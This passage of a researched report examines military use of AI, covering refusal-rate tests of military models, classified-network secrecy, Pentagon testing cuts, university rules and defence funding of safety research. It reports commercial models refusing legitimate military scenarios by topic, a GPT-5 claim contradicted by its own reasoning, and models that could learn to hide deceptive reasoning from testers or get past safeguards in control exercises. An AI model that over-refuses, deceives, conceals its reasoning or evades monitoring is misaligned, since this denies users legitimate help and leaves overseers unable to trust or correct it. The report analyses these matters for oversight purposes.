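| gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, a military version of gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 96.7% |
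| EdgeRunner 20B, altered to refuse less | 69.5% | 29.0% |
| EdgeRunner Medium, a military version of Mistral Small 3.2 | 63.7% | 33.8% |

EdgeRunner trained its 20B model on military subjects, but the model still refused almost exactly as often as the OpenAI model it was built on, so the training evidently did not teach it when to help a soldier. The company then altered the model to suppress refusals, which raised the share of questions it answered by 66.5 percentage points and lowered its scores on other military tasks by an average of 2 per cent. When the company pushed the share above 90 per cent, those scores fell by 12 per cent or more. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that a military needs models whose later training never included the kind of safety data that produces these refusals, though they would keep safety behaviours that do not interfere with a mission.

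EdgeRunner sells military models, so this conclusion suits its business. Every question in its test is also legitimate, so the results cannot show whether the altered model would still refuse an unlawful order. The "minimal refusal rates" that the Pentagon sought from OpenAI have the same limitation.

Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) found far fewer refusals in *ARMOR 2025*, which was partly funded by the US Office of Naval Research. They wrote 519 multiple-choice questions from US military texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics, and none of the 21 models they tested refused more than 1.7 per cent of them. But they had screened the questions by hand to avoid violence, whereas EdgeRunner's veterans had looked for questions likely to cause trouble. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3 per cent of the questions in *ARMOR 2025* and 25.8 per cent in EdgeRunner's test. Neither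 figure is an estimate of how often a soldier would meet a refusal in a normal day's work.

*WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios and found that how often a model refused did not predict how lawfully it acted when it answered. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites another 27 per cent. The commercial models available only through a company's servers refused every scenario connected with the Arab-Israeli conflict, which suggests that their filters react more to sensitive subjects than to legal issues. If so, a military that removes refusals loses less legal protection than it might seem to, but it still has to build that protection some other way.

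Developers can also fix much of this without removing safeguards entirely, as Anthropic did when its model refused legitimate prompts from the US public health agency. To do so, they need to see which requests the model refuses.

### What stays on the classified network

When a model fails in civilian use, its developer can find the conversation in its logs, reproduce the fault and add it to its tests. Sometimes the developer publishes the case, and other laboratories check their own models for the same fault. On a classified network, the developer may be unable to see the conversation. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it depended on whatever feedback the department chose to give.

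Engineers with security clearances, such as those OpenAI has promised to provide, may be able to read the logs and correct the model. But they cannot show a secret conversation to colleagues without clearance or publish it in a paper. At best they can pass on a general lesson with the details removed, which other researchers have to accept without seeing the evidence. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) adds that military classification hides how forces use a model and corporate secrecy hides how the company built it.

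Secrecy affects research on unclassified material too. EdgeRunner keeps its military test sets private for national security reasons and offers audits only to US military personnel and civil servants. It has released one of its three refusal datasets, which contains machine-written questions that it says are often unrealistic. A university researcher could not check the results in the table above against the veterans' questions.

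The loss will matter more as militaries adopt AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options, and promised to test it rigorously. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. One is that the system in use is the same as the one tested. An agent that remembers past sessions can behave differently from week to week even if nobody updates it.

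Some evidence about an agent's safety can therefore come only from observing it after deployment. Richard and colleagues think testers may still be able to support narrow claims, for instance that an agent works within a defined set of missions and that its results vary between runs by a known amount. They would also give each piece of evidence an expiry date and make a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. But if the agent runs on a classified network, the evidence from deployment will stay there unless officials choose to release some of it.

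Nobody has published a count of the lessons lost in this way, so the size of the effect is unknown. Supplying a military does not automatically teach a developer about military failures. A company that cannot read the logs may learn little more than one that stayed away. The research benefit of taking part depends on the developer's access to incidents and its freedom to describe them.

### Did defence already have better methods?

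Khlaaf and Myers West argue that defence already had strict safety engineering and did not need AI companies to introduce it. They say the companies are weakening it by using its vocabulary in a looser sense, and call this "safety revisionism".

Khlaaf and Myers West begin their argument by asking how safe is safe enough. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and later on civilian nuclear power, helped to quantify the answer. A society's risk tolerance is how much risk it is willing to bear. A risk threshold is the level above which somebody must act to reduce the risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, or 100 deaths a year in a population of a million. Designers were to aim far lower. Khlaaf and Myers West give the design target as both 10<sup>-8</sup> deaths per person per year and 0.1 deaths per million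 people. These figures differ by a factor of ten, but even the looser one is a thousand times stricter than the upper limit.

Starr thought that engineers should calculate risks and that society should decide which to accept. Once a threshold for acceptable risk exists, engineers can work out how reliable each protective part of a system has to be. They often express this as a safety integrity level, which limits how often the part may fail when it is needed.

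| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Risk falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The upper levels are very hard to demonstrate by testing alone. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the minimum for level 4, a tester needs about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. The best models in the study by Johns and colleagues got 4.6 per cent of the questions wrong. This comparison gives only a rough idea of the gap, because a wrong answer in a quiz is not the same as a failed safety system.

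Khlaaf and Myers West object to how AI companies use the terms "safety", "alignment" and "safety case". In engineering, a safe system does not harm people or its surroundings, even when it does exactly what its operator intended. Alignment means only that the system does what was intended, so a perfectly aligned weapon could still be unsafe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one particular use in a defined environment, and it is supposed to show that the system meets a threshold set beforehand. They criticise Google DeepMind for using safety cases to set those thresholds, and other proposals for stating that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a number.

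In computer security, red-teaming is a staged attack that tests how well an organisation detects and responds to a real one. AI companies use the word for prompting a model until it produces something harmful and then adjusting its safeguards. This process can find faults, but it does not measure how likely they are to occur in a given military use. Khlaaf and Myers West compare it with certification in aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and would not certify a vehicle for general use.

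They warn that an official may hear familiar terms and assume that the usual proof supports them. They cite Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI. The task force tested general capabilities instead of building on traditional safety practice, and the Pentagon followed it with a unit for rapid experimentation. They also fear that weak military standards will spread to civilian infrastructure, because the military and civilian sectors borrow standards from each other.

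They make a convincing case that the vocabulary has changed. They offer less evidence that the change has lowered standards, since they do not identify a system that officials approved only because of the new terms. Pressure to field AI quickly could have produced the same approvals under any vocabulary. They also treat the idea that a model might work against its operators as speculation. That view has become harder to defend. CNAS reports that in tests on conversations typical of real use, OpenAI caught GPT-5 making claims that its own written reasoning contradicted.

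Traditional safety methods also have limits. An engineer can build a fault tree for a pump because engineers know how its parts fail, but nobody has a comparable list of failures for a neural network. The assumptions that Richard and colleagues found to be weakened belong to established testing practice, so returning to that practice would not be enough for AI agents. Safety engineering can supply what AI evaluation most lacks, a numerical limit tied to a specific use, and AI researchers can contribute knowledge of how models fail.

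If CNAS is right, a capable developer that abstains deprives the military of expertise it cannot easily replace. If Khlaaf and Myers West are right, the developer's arrival may itself lower the standard, and its absence would do some good. But a rival AI company would probably bring the same vocabulary, so one firm's refusal would protect the older standards only if the military then turned to stricter suppliers or did without.

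### Who tests for the Pentagon?

On either view, the Pentagon needs strong testers of its own, but it has been cutting them. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun had failed embarrassingly in trials. The office was meant to judge independently whether weapons work, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). He said parts of its work were redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. The claimed saving was $300 million a year (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office*, 2025).

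The cuts also reached outside experts. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded research centre, had supported the office for years, but the Pentagon terminated all of that work, according to a letter quoted in CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*.

A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, linked the smaller workforce to weapons that reached troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they work and survive (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). In August 2026 the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*), so outside researchers lost one of the few regular sources on how military systems perform in trials.

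The test office oversees major weapons systems, and a language model that staff use for planning may never count as one. In 2022 the Pentagon chose another office to oversee the responsible use of AI, but that office is also short of staff. It had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a GAO finding reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

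Congress has meanwhile added to the work. By CNAS's account, four sections of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the yearly law that sets defence policy, bear on the testing and oversight of AI:

- Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models.
- Section 1535 sets up a senior committee to develop policy on advanced AI.
- Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies to create standards and facilities for testing AI before they buy it, including commercial models for classified networks.
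- Section 224 provides for National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institutes.

CNAS suggests that these institutes could help build realistic copies of military systems in which to test models, much as cybersecurity teams practise on simulated networks. Researchers could then begin to measure whether a military setting changes a model's behaviour. CNAS also recommends exercises in which a team plays a model working against its operators and tries to get past the safeguards around it. These exercises do not rely on the model behaving well under test, so a model's ability to recognise evaluations would not invalidate the results.

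Work of this kind takes skilled people, and unskilled testing can do harm. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can sometimes find an intention to deceive in that reasoning. If officials rejected every model whose reasoning contained such a passage, developers could train models to leave these passages out, and testers would lose the evidence even though the models might still intend to deceive. CNAS therefore wants the government to hire people who understand alignment, and to give outside experts security clearances in advance so that it can call on them in a crisis.

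Abstaining companies did not cause the shortage of testers. Hegseth ordered the cuts while Anthropic was still supplying models, nine months before the Pentagon broke with the company.

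## How do university limits and defence funding shape safety and ethics research?

The Pentagon's shortage of testers makes universities more important, because they train people who could become testers and do much of the basic research behind new evaluation methods. Some universities and academic bodies refuse some or all military work. Others take defence money, a little of which pays for safety research.

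### What the rules forbid

| Rule | What it forbids | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Boycott of KAIST, South Korea, 2018 | Developing autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control | Foreign researchers refuse to collaborate |
| Science Council of Japan statements, 1950, 1967 and 2017 | Research for war or for military purposes | Moral pressure, and reviews that each university runs for itself |
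| German civil clauses, since 1986 | Research for military purposes, in wording that varies | University statutes, sometimes with an ethics committee |
| US campus bans on classified work | Secret research on campus, whoever pays for it | The university declines the contract |
| Proposal for game AI conferences, 2021 | Papers by military-affiliated authors or with military aims | Organisers would reject the paper |

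KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, opened its centre with the arms maker Hanwha Systems in February 2018. A newspaper reported that the centre would join the global competition to develop autonomous arms. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, organised a boycott of KAIST, and *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reprints the boycott letter. The signatories pledged not to visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. They came from 30 countries and included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, and Kuipers, who takes no military money.

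The president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave that promise within a day, and the signatories ended the boycott on 9 April, five days after announcing it. They had not asked KAIST to close the centre or end its partnership with Hanwha, and they arranged no inspections. Fortune (2018) reported that Walsh was broadly satisfied but still had "a few question marks" about KAIST's plans. A longer boycott could have harmed safety research, because it covered all of KAIST, including people uninvolved with weapons. Nobody appears to have compared the centre's projects before and after the promise.

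### Japan's rule and its reversal

Japan offers better evidence because its defence ministry counts the universities that apply to it for funding. The Science Council of Japan, the national academy founded in 1949, declared in 1950 that scientists should never do research for war, and in 1967 it said the same of research for military purposes. Both statements came from remorse over scientists' part in the Second World War.

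The Science Council of Japan's *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) affirmed them and objected to the funding of outside research that the defence ministry's procurement agency had begun in fiscal 2015. The Council objected that the agency chose projects for their likely usefulness to future defence equipment and that agency officials supervised the work in progress. It feared that the government would steer the research and restrict publication. It called for more money for civilian research and asked each university to review proposals on technical and ethical grounds, though it could not compel anyone to comply.

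According to the ministry, universities sent in 58 applications in 2015, 23 in 2016 and 22 in 2017. Most of the drop came before the Council's March 2017 statement, so the statement cannot explain it. In 2017 the programme's budget rose from ¥600 million to ¥11 billion, and companies responded with several times as many applications as the year before. Universities sent in no more than before, and by 2020 they were down to about ten a year. Companies were outside the Council's reach, so this difference suggests that the statement, or the university rules that followed it, held researchers back.

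The restraint has since weakened. In 2022 the Council acknowledged that civilian and military technology overlap, a change that Asia Education Review calls a reversal. Applications from universities and other academic institutions rose from 123 in fiscal 2025 to 291 in fiscal 2026, about seven times the fiscal 2024 number, according to J-CAST ニュース's *小泉進次郎防衛相、防衛研究への大学応募急増を歓迎 「姿勢は明らかに変わってきた」* (2026). The defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said that academia's attitude to defence had clearly changed. The ministry accepted 30 of the applications, from 19 universities, according to しんぶん赤旗's *主張/軍民両用研究/研究者を欺く軍事動員やめよ* (2026), a Communist Party newspaper editorial that opposes the programme.

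A change of attitude is only one possible cause of the rise. A new ¥1 billion subsidy lets scientists pursue their own research instead of filling defence orders, and in 2026 the ministry added medical topics such as wound treatment and post-traumatic stress. Some of the new applicants may be medical researchers with no interest in weapons. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) names financial pressure and geopolitical instability as reasons for the shift, and reports experts' warnings against giving up academic freedom. Because the counts cover every field the programme funds, they show how a rule affects demand for defence money but not how it affects AI safety research in particular.

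Under a law passed in June 2025, the Council was due to stop being a government institution in October 2026 and become a special corporation. The reform's supporters presented this as a step towards independence. Odanaka (2025), in *Science for Society, Yes, but How?*, argues that it will reduce the Council's independence, because the new body will still depend on public money and the government takes this as grounds for a say in its finances and operations. Odanaka is secretary of one of the Council's sections and so has a stake in the matter. Six former presidents also deplored the law. Japan Press (2025), which also opposes the law, reported that auditors and evaluators appointed by the prime minister would monitor the Council. The change of status came too late to explain the applications, since the ministry announced that year's results in the same month.

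In July 2026 the Japanese government adopted a strategy to build foundations for defence research at universities and national institutes, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech*. In November しんぶん赤旗's *武器開発研究 大学に委託/軍事研究所設置も狙う 防衛省の下請け機関化* (2026) reported that the defence ministry planned to commission universities to do weapons research, starting in fiscal 2027 or later. That would go well beyond the existing programme, which pays for basic research with possible military uses.

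### Civil clauses, secrecy bans and conference rules

In Germany, individual universities make this commitment through civil clauses. Bremen adopted the first in 1986, and about 70 institutions now have one. Some refer doubtful projects to an ethics committee, while others treat the clause as little more than a statement of principle. Germany's constitution protects freedom of research, so lawyers disagree about whether a university may stop a professor from pursuing a lawful project.

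In July 2024, Bavaria passed a law that forbids its universities to limit research to civilian uses. The law also directs them to cooperate with the armed forces, and makes cooperation compulsory where the state government finds that national security requires it. In 2025 opponents, including the education union GEW, asked Bavaria's constitutional court to strike the law down. They too appeal to academic freedom, by which they mean a university's freedom to decide what it will not do.

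Bavaria's law will be a poor test of how civil clauses affect research, because few if any Bavarian universities had such a clause when the law passed. A better test would be North Rhine-Westphalia, which wrote a peace obligation for universities into state law in 2014 and removed it in 2019. A researcher could compare what its universities studied before, during and after that period. No published study appears to have made this comparison for safety or ethics research.

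American universities object to secrecy more often than to military purposes. Stanford's faculty turned against classified research in 1969, after students occupied an electronics laboratory. The protests at MIT took place that same spring. Both universities keep classified work off campus but accept unclassified defence grants. This is made easier by a 1985 presidential directive, under which the results of fundamental research should normally remain unrestricted.

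A safety researcher loses very little funding under a university rule against classified research, because most defence money for universities pays for publishable basic research. The researcher does lose access to classified records of how models fail in military use. MIT partly avoids this problem by keeping Lincoln Laboratory, where staff may do classified work.

Conferences could also refuse military work. Cook (2021), in *The Social Responsibility of Game AI*, made such a proposal for research on AI in games, where the simulated battles that entertain players can also help to train military planners. Cook searched five years of papers from two conferences and found 28 with military funding or military-affiliated authors, 15 of them from the latest year. This is probably an undercount, because most papers do not state their funding. Cook proposed that organisers should:

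1. refuse papers by authors who work for or are affiliated with armed forces, intelligence agencies or defence companies
2. refuse papers whose stated aims are military
3. require authors to disclose indirect military links, such as a defence partner on a civilian grant
4. help colleagues move away from defence money, even for projects with no military purpose.

A ban on affiliations would exclude a military laboratory's paper on preventing accidents along with its paper on targeting. Authors could evade the ban on military aims by not stating those aims. The disclosure rule is the most useful for studying the effects of abstention, because it would let researchers measure military funding. Cook calls some of the proposals ideal end points and does not estimate what research the conferences would lose.

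### The explainable AI programme

DARPA's explainable AI programme (XAI) is the best historical test of whether defence money can build a field of safety research. By 2015 neural networks were outperforming older methods, but their users could not see how they reached an answer. Software might recommend that an intelligence analyst watch a group of vehicles, and the analyst could not judge whether it had found a real pattern. *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, by Gunning and Aha, gives the aim as systems that users can understand and "appropriately trust". This means relying on a system when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong, so an explanation that only made users more confident would fail.

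DARPA called for proposals in August 2016 and work began in May 2017. Eleven teams built systems that could generate explanations of their own outputs, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. Oregon State University announced an award of $6.5 million over four years. If all 12 teams received the same amount, the programme cost about $78 million, though the awards probably varied.

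The teams tried three approaches. Some built models simple enough to read directly. Others kept the neural network and added a way to explain its answers, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced each answer. A third approach was to fit a simpler model to the network's behaviour without examining its inner workings.

They then tested the explanations on about 12,700 people, most of them online. This was unusual, since computer scientists often judged an explanation by whether it looked sensible to them. The evaluators also wrote a system for scoring the design of the user studies. DARPA had expected the most accurate models to be the hardest to explain, but some teams found that training a model to produce explanations made it more accurate.

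Other parts of the programme went less well. DARPA dropped its plan to give every team the same test problems in favour of a wider range of subjects, which made the methods harder to compare. The psychology team described how explanation works but could not turn that description into a model that a computer could run. The programme's managers concluded that no single method suits every user.

Some popular methods in the wider field also proved less informative than they looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a network's output. Scrambling the network's learned numbers erased what it had learned, but some methods still produced much the same picture. An analyst would have learned little about the network's reasoning from such a picture. The team worked mainly at Google, so civilian research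 provided an important check on a line of work that DARPA was also funding.

XAI produced papers, code and a public toolkit, and the Pentagon's test office still described the programme in *XAI* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2022). Its influence on later safety research is harder to establish. Researchers had published well-known explanation methods before it started, and much of today's interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a neural network, grew out of teams at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Defence money enlarged the field and improved its experiments, but the field would have existed without it.

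The programme also shows how much the academic rules differ in practice. The promise that ended the KAIST boycott would have allowed a university to take part, since XAI developed no weapons. An American ban on classified work would also have allowed it, because the teams could publish. A strict civil clause might have forbidden it, since the intended users were military. A Japanese review committee would have had to weigh open publication against close supervision by a defence agency, which the Council had criticised. Cook's fourth proposal would have encouraged researchers to find another sponsor. A university that followed the strictest of these rules would have given up money for safety research without preventing any weapon from being built.

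### DARPA's new programmes

DARPA has since sought out alignment researchers directly. AICRAFT, which the software company AE Studio runs with DARPA funding, is meant for researchers in AI control, alignment and interpretability who have more ideas than time to test them. It offered six researchers a team of engineers for two weeks each, and applications closed in March 2026. Each researcher contributes about four hours in total and receives $1,000 and a report on the results. The best pilots may continue for three months. The funding is classified as 6.1, basic research, but the announcement started an argument among safety researchers about whether to work for a military at all.

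AI Forge is much larger. DARPA developed it with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of basic research in American universities, and works on it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. It covers AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. A forum of companies, universities and government bodies will choose and fund projects, which universities will lead, and a non-profit will handle administration.

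In 2026 DARPA issued a request for information asking universities what they could contribute, and received nearly 130 responses. Each university could send only one, and a senior official had to authorise it, so the responses reflect institutional interest across the country. However, responding did not commit a university to accept DARPA's terms, and individual researchers may still decline to join a project that their university supports.

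Civilian agencies and philanthropists pay for similar research, which puts the defence programmes in proportion.

| Programme | Who pays | Size |
|---|---|---|
| XAI, 2017–2021 | DARPA | Perhaps $78 million over four years |
| AICRAFT, 2026 | DARPA | Six two-week pilots |
| AI Forge, announced projects | DARPA and partners | $750,000 to $3 million or more each, for up to a year |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, from 2023 | NSF and Open Philanthropy | $20 million |
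| Call for technical safety research, 2025 | Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | About $40 million |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and partners | £15 million at launch |

AICRAFT amounts to 12 weeks of a team's time, which is enough to test a way of working but far too little to build a research field. AI Forge would need to fund about 13 projects at $3 million each to match Coefficient Giving's $40 million call. The Pentagon could easily afford that, as it is less than 2 per cent of its 2027 request for basic research. For now, a university researcher who refuses defence money can apply to civilian sponsors of comparable size. Developers probably spend more on safety than any programme in the table, but they seldom publish the amount.

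A developer that abstains from military work may lose more influence than money. DARPA drew up AI Forge's list of research problems with eight leading AI companies and more than 15 chief AI officers from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. It also presents the programme to companies as a way to gain credibility in national security and help shape how the government verifies AI systems. A developer that abstained from all military work would leave this influence to its competitors.

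### Whether the money bends the agenda

Historians have long debated how military funding affected American physics. In *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), Paul Forman argued that it changed the subject itself after the Second World War, when defence and atomic energy agencies supplied nearly all federal money for university physics. In his account, physicists felt free because they chose their own projects, but they increasingly chose work on devices and techniques that the armed forces could use. One of his main examples is the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser. Physicists with wartime radar experience developed it with support from military sponsors who wanted to exploit shorter wavelengths.

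Daniel Kevles's reply, *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990), accepted that military money had mattered enormously but denied that it had led physicists away from some truer physics they would otherwise have pursued. On this view, physics is whatever physicists do. Physicists also did a great deal of work with no obvious military use, some of it supported by defence agencies.

Neither historian could observe what physicists would have studied without defence funding. AI safety is easier to examine because civilian and military sponsors both fund it now. A researcher could sort the two groups' grants by topic and see where they differ.

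The Mansfield Amendment, an American law of 1969, provides a partial test. It barred the Pentagon from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". Senator Mike Mansfield wanted civilian agencies to take over basic research, so that universities would depend less on the military. A year later, Congress softened the wording to require only a potential relationship, in the defence secretary's opinion.

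Few existing projects failed the strict test, partly because officials could usually describe a military use for them. NSF took over some of the work, including a group of university materials laboratories in 1972. Over the next few years, DARPA moved its AI funding towards shorter projects with clearer applications. Historians often connect this shift with the amendment, although tight budgets and disappointment with AI's progress also encouraged it. The episode shows that a sponsor's rules can alter a research agenda without dictating researchers' conclusions, and that replacing military funding with civilian funding requires a deliberate decision and a budget.

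AI Forge's three research areas are also priorities for civilian sponsors, so there is little sign that defence funding has distorted the choice of areas. Any distortion would appear in the choice of projects, because the same areas could include both work on making a model refuse unlawful orders and work on making it refuse less. DARPA's stated hypothesis is that the research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. A project that found good reasons not to adopt a system would be a poor result by that measure, even though it would be useful to the public.

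XAI had this kind of bias. Its explanations were mainly for the person operating the system, who needs to know whether to rely on a recommendation. Someone harmed by a strike, or a court examining it afterwards, would need a different explanation. The programme's managers recognised that people's needs differed, but the sponsor's needs determined whose explanations took priority.

### The warnings about academic freedom

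Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, expect more pressure of this sort as autonomous weapons become central to national defence. They predict that military funding will draw more researchers and institutions into weapons projects, and that governments will concentrate academic AI funding on dual-use topics. They point to China, where leading universities already take part in AI weapons programmes.

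Simmons-Edler and colleagues also worry that if officials come to see AI as they see nuclear weapons, they may censor papers, require security clearances or restrict researchers' travel. The United States has already barred some Chinese researchers from entering. They cite the earlier case of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who then led China's rocket programme.

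In their view, such controls would do little to stop the weapons, because the necessary software is already public and the hardware doesn't have to be powerful. The V-Bat, a military drone that can fly in swarms, needs a computer that performs 100 trillion operations a second, while American export controls on chips started at 4,800 trillion.

These warnings are forecasts, supported by historical parallels and a few recent cases. Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not measure how many researchers have moved into weapons work or how many papers officials have blocked. XAI is evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts, since it was a large AI programme paid for by a defence agency, and its teams published openly. But its research was on explaining AI systems' decisions, at a time when governments considered AI less important to their security. A project on defeating an enemy's AI might face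 much tighter limits on publication.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want universities to treat military money as many already treat industry money, by training researchers in the ethics of such funding and reviewing where it comes from. They would let universities keep defence grants whose military benefit is diffuse or unconnected with combat, so they are not calling for abstention. They also want universities to publish clear rules about which projects endanger their independence.

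That would help a university decide which contracts to accept. But neither it nor abstention would protect researchers from censorship or visa bans, which could affect even those who had never taken military money. Defending open publication may therefore require whole universities and academic societies to act, including members who accept defence grants.

### Defence money for ethics

Defence agencies have paid for ethics research for about two decades, mostly on how a machine should follow rules the military already accepts. The roboticist Ronald Arkin used US Army money to design an "ethical governor", software meant to stop an armed robot from firing when the laws of war forbid it. In 2014 the Office of Naval Research gave $7.5 million to a group of universities to study moral reasoning in robots. DARPA's ASIMOV programme, announced in 2024, seeks ways to measure how ethically difficult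 a military task is and whether an autonomous system is ready for it.

*ARMOR 2025*, which the Office of Naval Research helped to fund, fits the same pattern. A model scores well on it by agreeing with existing military doctrine. That is useful if soldiers will use the model, but the score cannot show whether the doctrine is right.

A defence agency has less reason to pay for ethics research that might rule out a weapon it wants. Arkin designed his governor on the assumption that armed robots may be worth building, which many of the KAIST signatories disputed. Researchers can hold Arkin's view without being paid to, so the pattern may come more from agencies' choice of projects than from pressure on individuals.

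There is little good evidence on whether defence-funded research is independent of its sponsors. *ARMOR 2025* and the work on the ethical governor were both published, and *ARMOR 2025* reported errors by every model it tested. But those errors reflect worse on the companies that make the models than on the navy, which helped pay for the test. A defence-funded study that criticised its sponsor's policy would be stronger evidence of independence.

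Sponsors can also end a line of research by withdrawing funding, even if they never influence its findings. The Pentagon started the Minerva Research Initiative in 2008 to fund university social science on conflict and security. In March 2025 the Pentagon cancelled 91 social science studies, including Minerva projects, and said this would save more than $30 million in the first year. Minerva scholars lost their funding because the Pentagon's priorities had changed, regardless of the quality of their work.

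Ethics research needs less equipment than large engineering programmes, so other sponsors can fund it more easily. Philanthropists will pay for work on military AI, as Coefficient Giving did when it supported CNAS's *Off Target*. Researchers with such funding can freely question a weapon's purpose, but they still depend on the military for evidence of how commanders use it.

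## What pushes large AI firms and their researchers towards or away from military work?

Defence agencies influence university research mainly through grants. A large AI firm, however, can do without the money from any one defence contract, so it gives more weight to related business and the possible consequences of refusing. Its researchers are concerned mainly about how the military will use their work.

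### What a Pentagon contract is worth

In July 2025, the Pentagon gave four AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Google's cloud business took in $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $270 million a day (李, 2026, *谷歌AI部门大洗牌，首席科学家Jeff Dean离职*). The full $200 million would therefore add less than one day's cloud revenue. The same sum meant more to the other three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which were much smaller.

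Anthropic stood to lose far more than its contract. It says that being designated a supply-chain risk cost it billions of dollars in business, at least ten times the contract's ceiling. Anthropic was suing the government and had reason to estimate its losses high, but they would exceed the ceiling even if the true figure were several times smaller.

Cloud computing contracts can be worth more than any of the 2025 contracts. In 2018, Google declined to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion (Detrick, 2018, *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*). Google cited its new AI principles, but it also lacked the certifications needed to handle classified data (AIwire, 2018). It might not have won the contract, so its principles probably cost it much less than $10 billion.

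By March 2026 Google was preparing to supply AI agents for unclassified work to the Pentagon's workforce of three million, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic feud could help Google* (2026). A supplier with that many users is well placed to sell the department more. A dispute with the Pentagon can also affect a firm's sales to other agencies. President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology covered the whole federal government, including civilian agencies that had no part in the dispute over weapons.

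A company may also want the government's goodwill in matters unrelated to defence. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who worked at Google DeepMind until June 2026, warned senior colleagues in a memo that Google would probably accept the Pentagon's terms. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he recalls pointing to Google's large share of government contracts and its exposure to antitrust action. He did not take part in the decision to sign. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, speculated in a 2025 interview that the company had dropped its weapons ban because it feared the administration would treat it badly, but he said he had no inside information.

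Each company that signs an agreement with the military makes it harder for the next to refuse. As the journalist Beatrice Nolan reported in Fortune, Google could argue that rivals had already accepted similar language and that refusing it carried legal and business risks. Turner had hoped that a second refusal would encourage others to refuse. Two large companies would have been harder to replace or punish than one. But Turner concedes that xAI would probably have supplied its models anyway.

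The Pentagon depends on its AI suppliers, which gives them some power over it. According to the Internet Governance Project's *What everyone is missing about Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), Anthropic was the first AI developer to build its models into work on classified networks, partly through a partnership with Palantir. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) found it still unclear in October whether the department had an adequate replacement for Anthropic's models. It cites reports that the department was using OpenAI's models more widely but struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has responded by signing more suppliers and saying that the department will never again rely on just one. If that works, each company will have less power to insist on limits on how its models are used.

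### How a past refusal counts against a supplier

The New York Times reported on 18 March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the Project Maven contract eight years earlier, after staff protests. Several of Google's leading AI researchers had just signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which added to the officials' concern. A former official told the newspaper that some members of the administration feared Google would withdraw again.

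The worry makes commercial sense because a military that builds its procedures around one company's model has to retrain staff, connect a new model to its systems and test everything again if the company leaves. Officials therefore have reason to demand firmer assurances from a supplier that has left before, even if it had good reasons. The suspicion can also outlast the policy behind the refusal. Google had removed its ban on weapons work 13 months before the report appeared.

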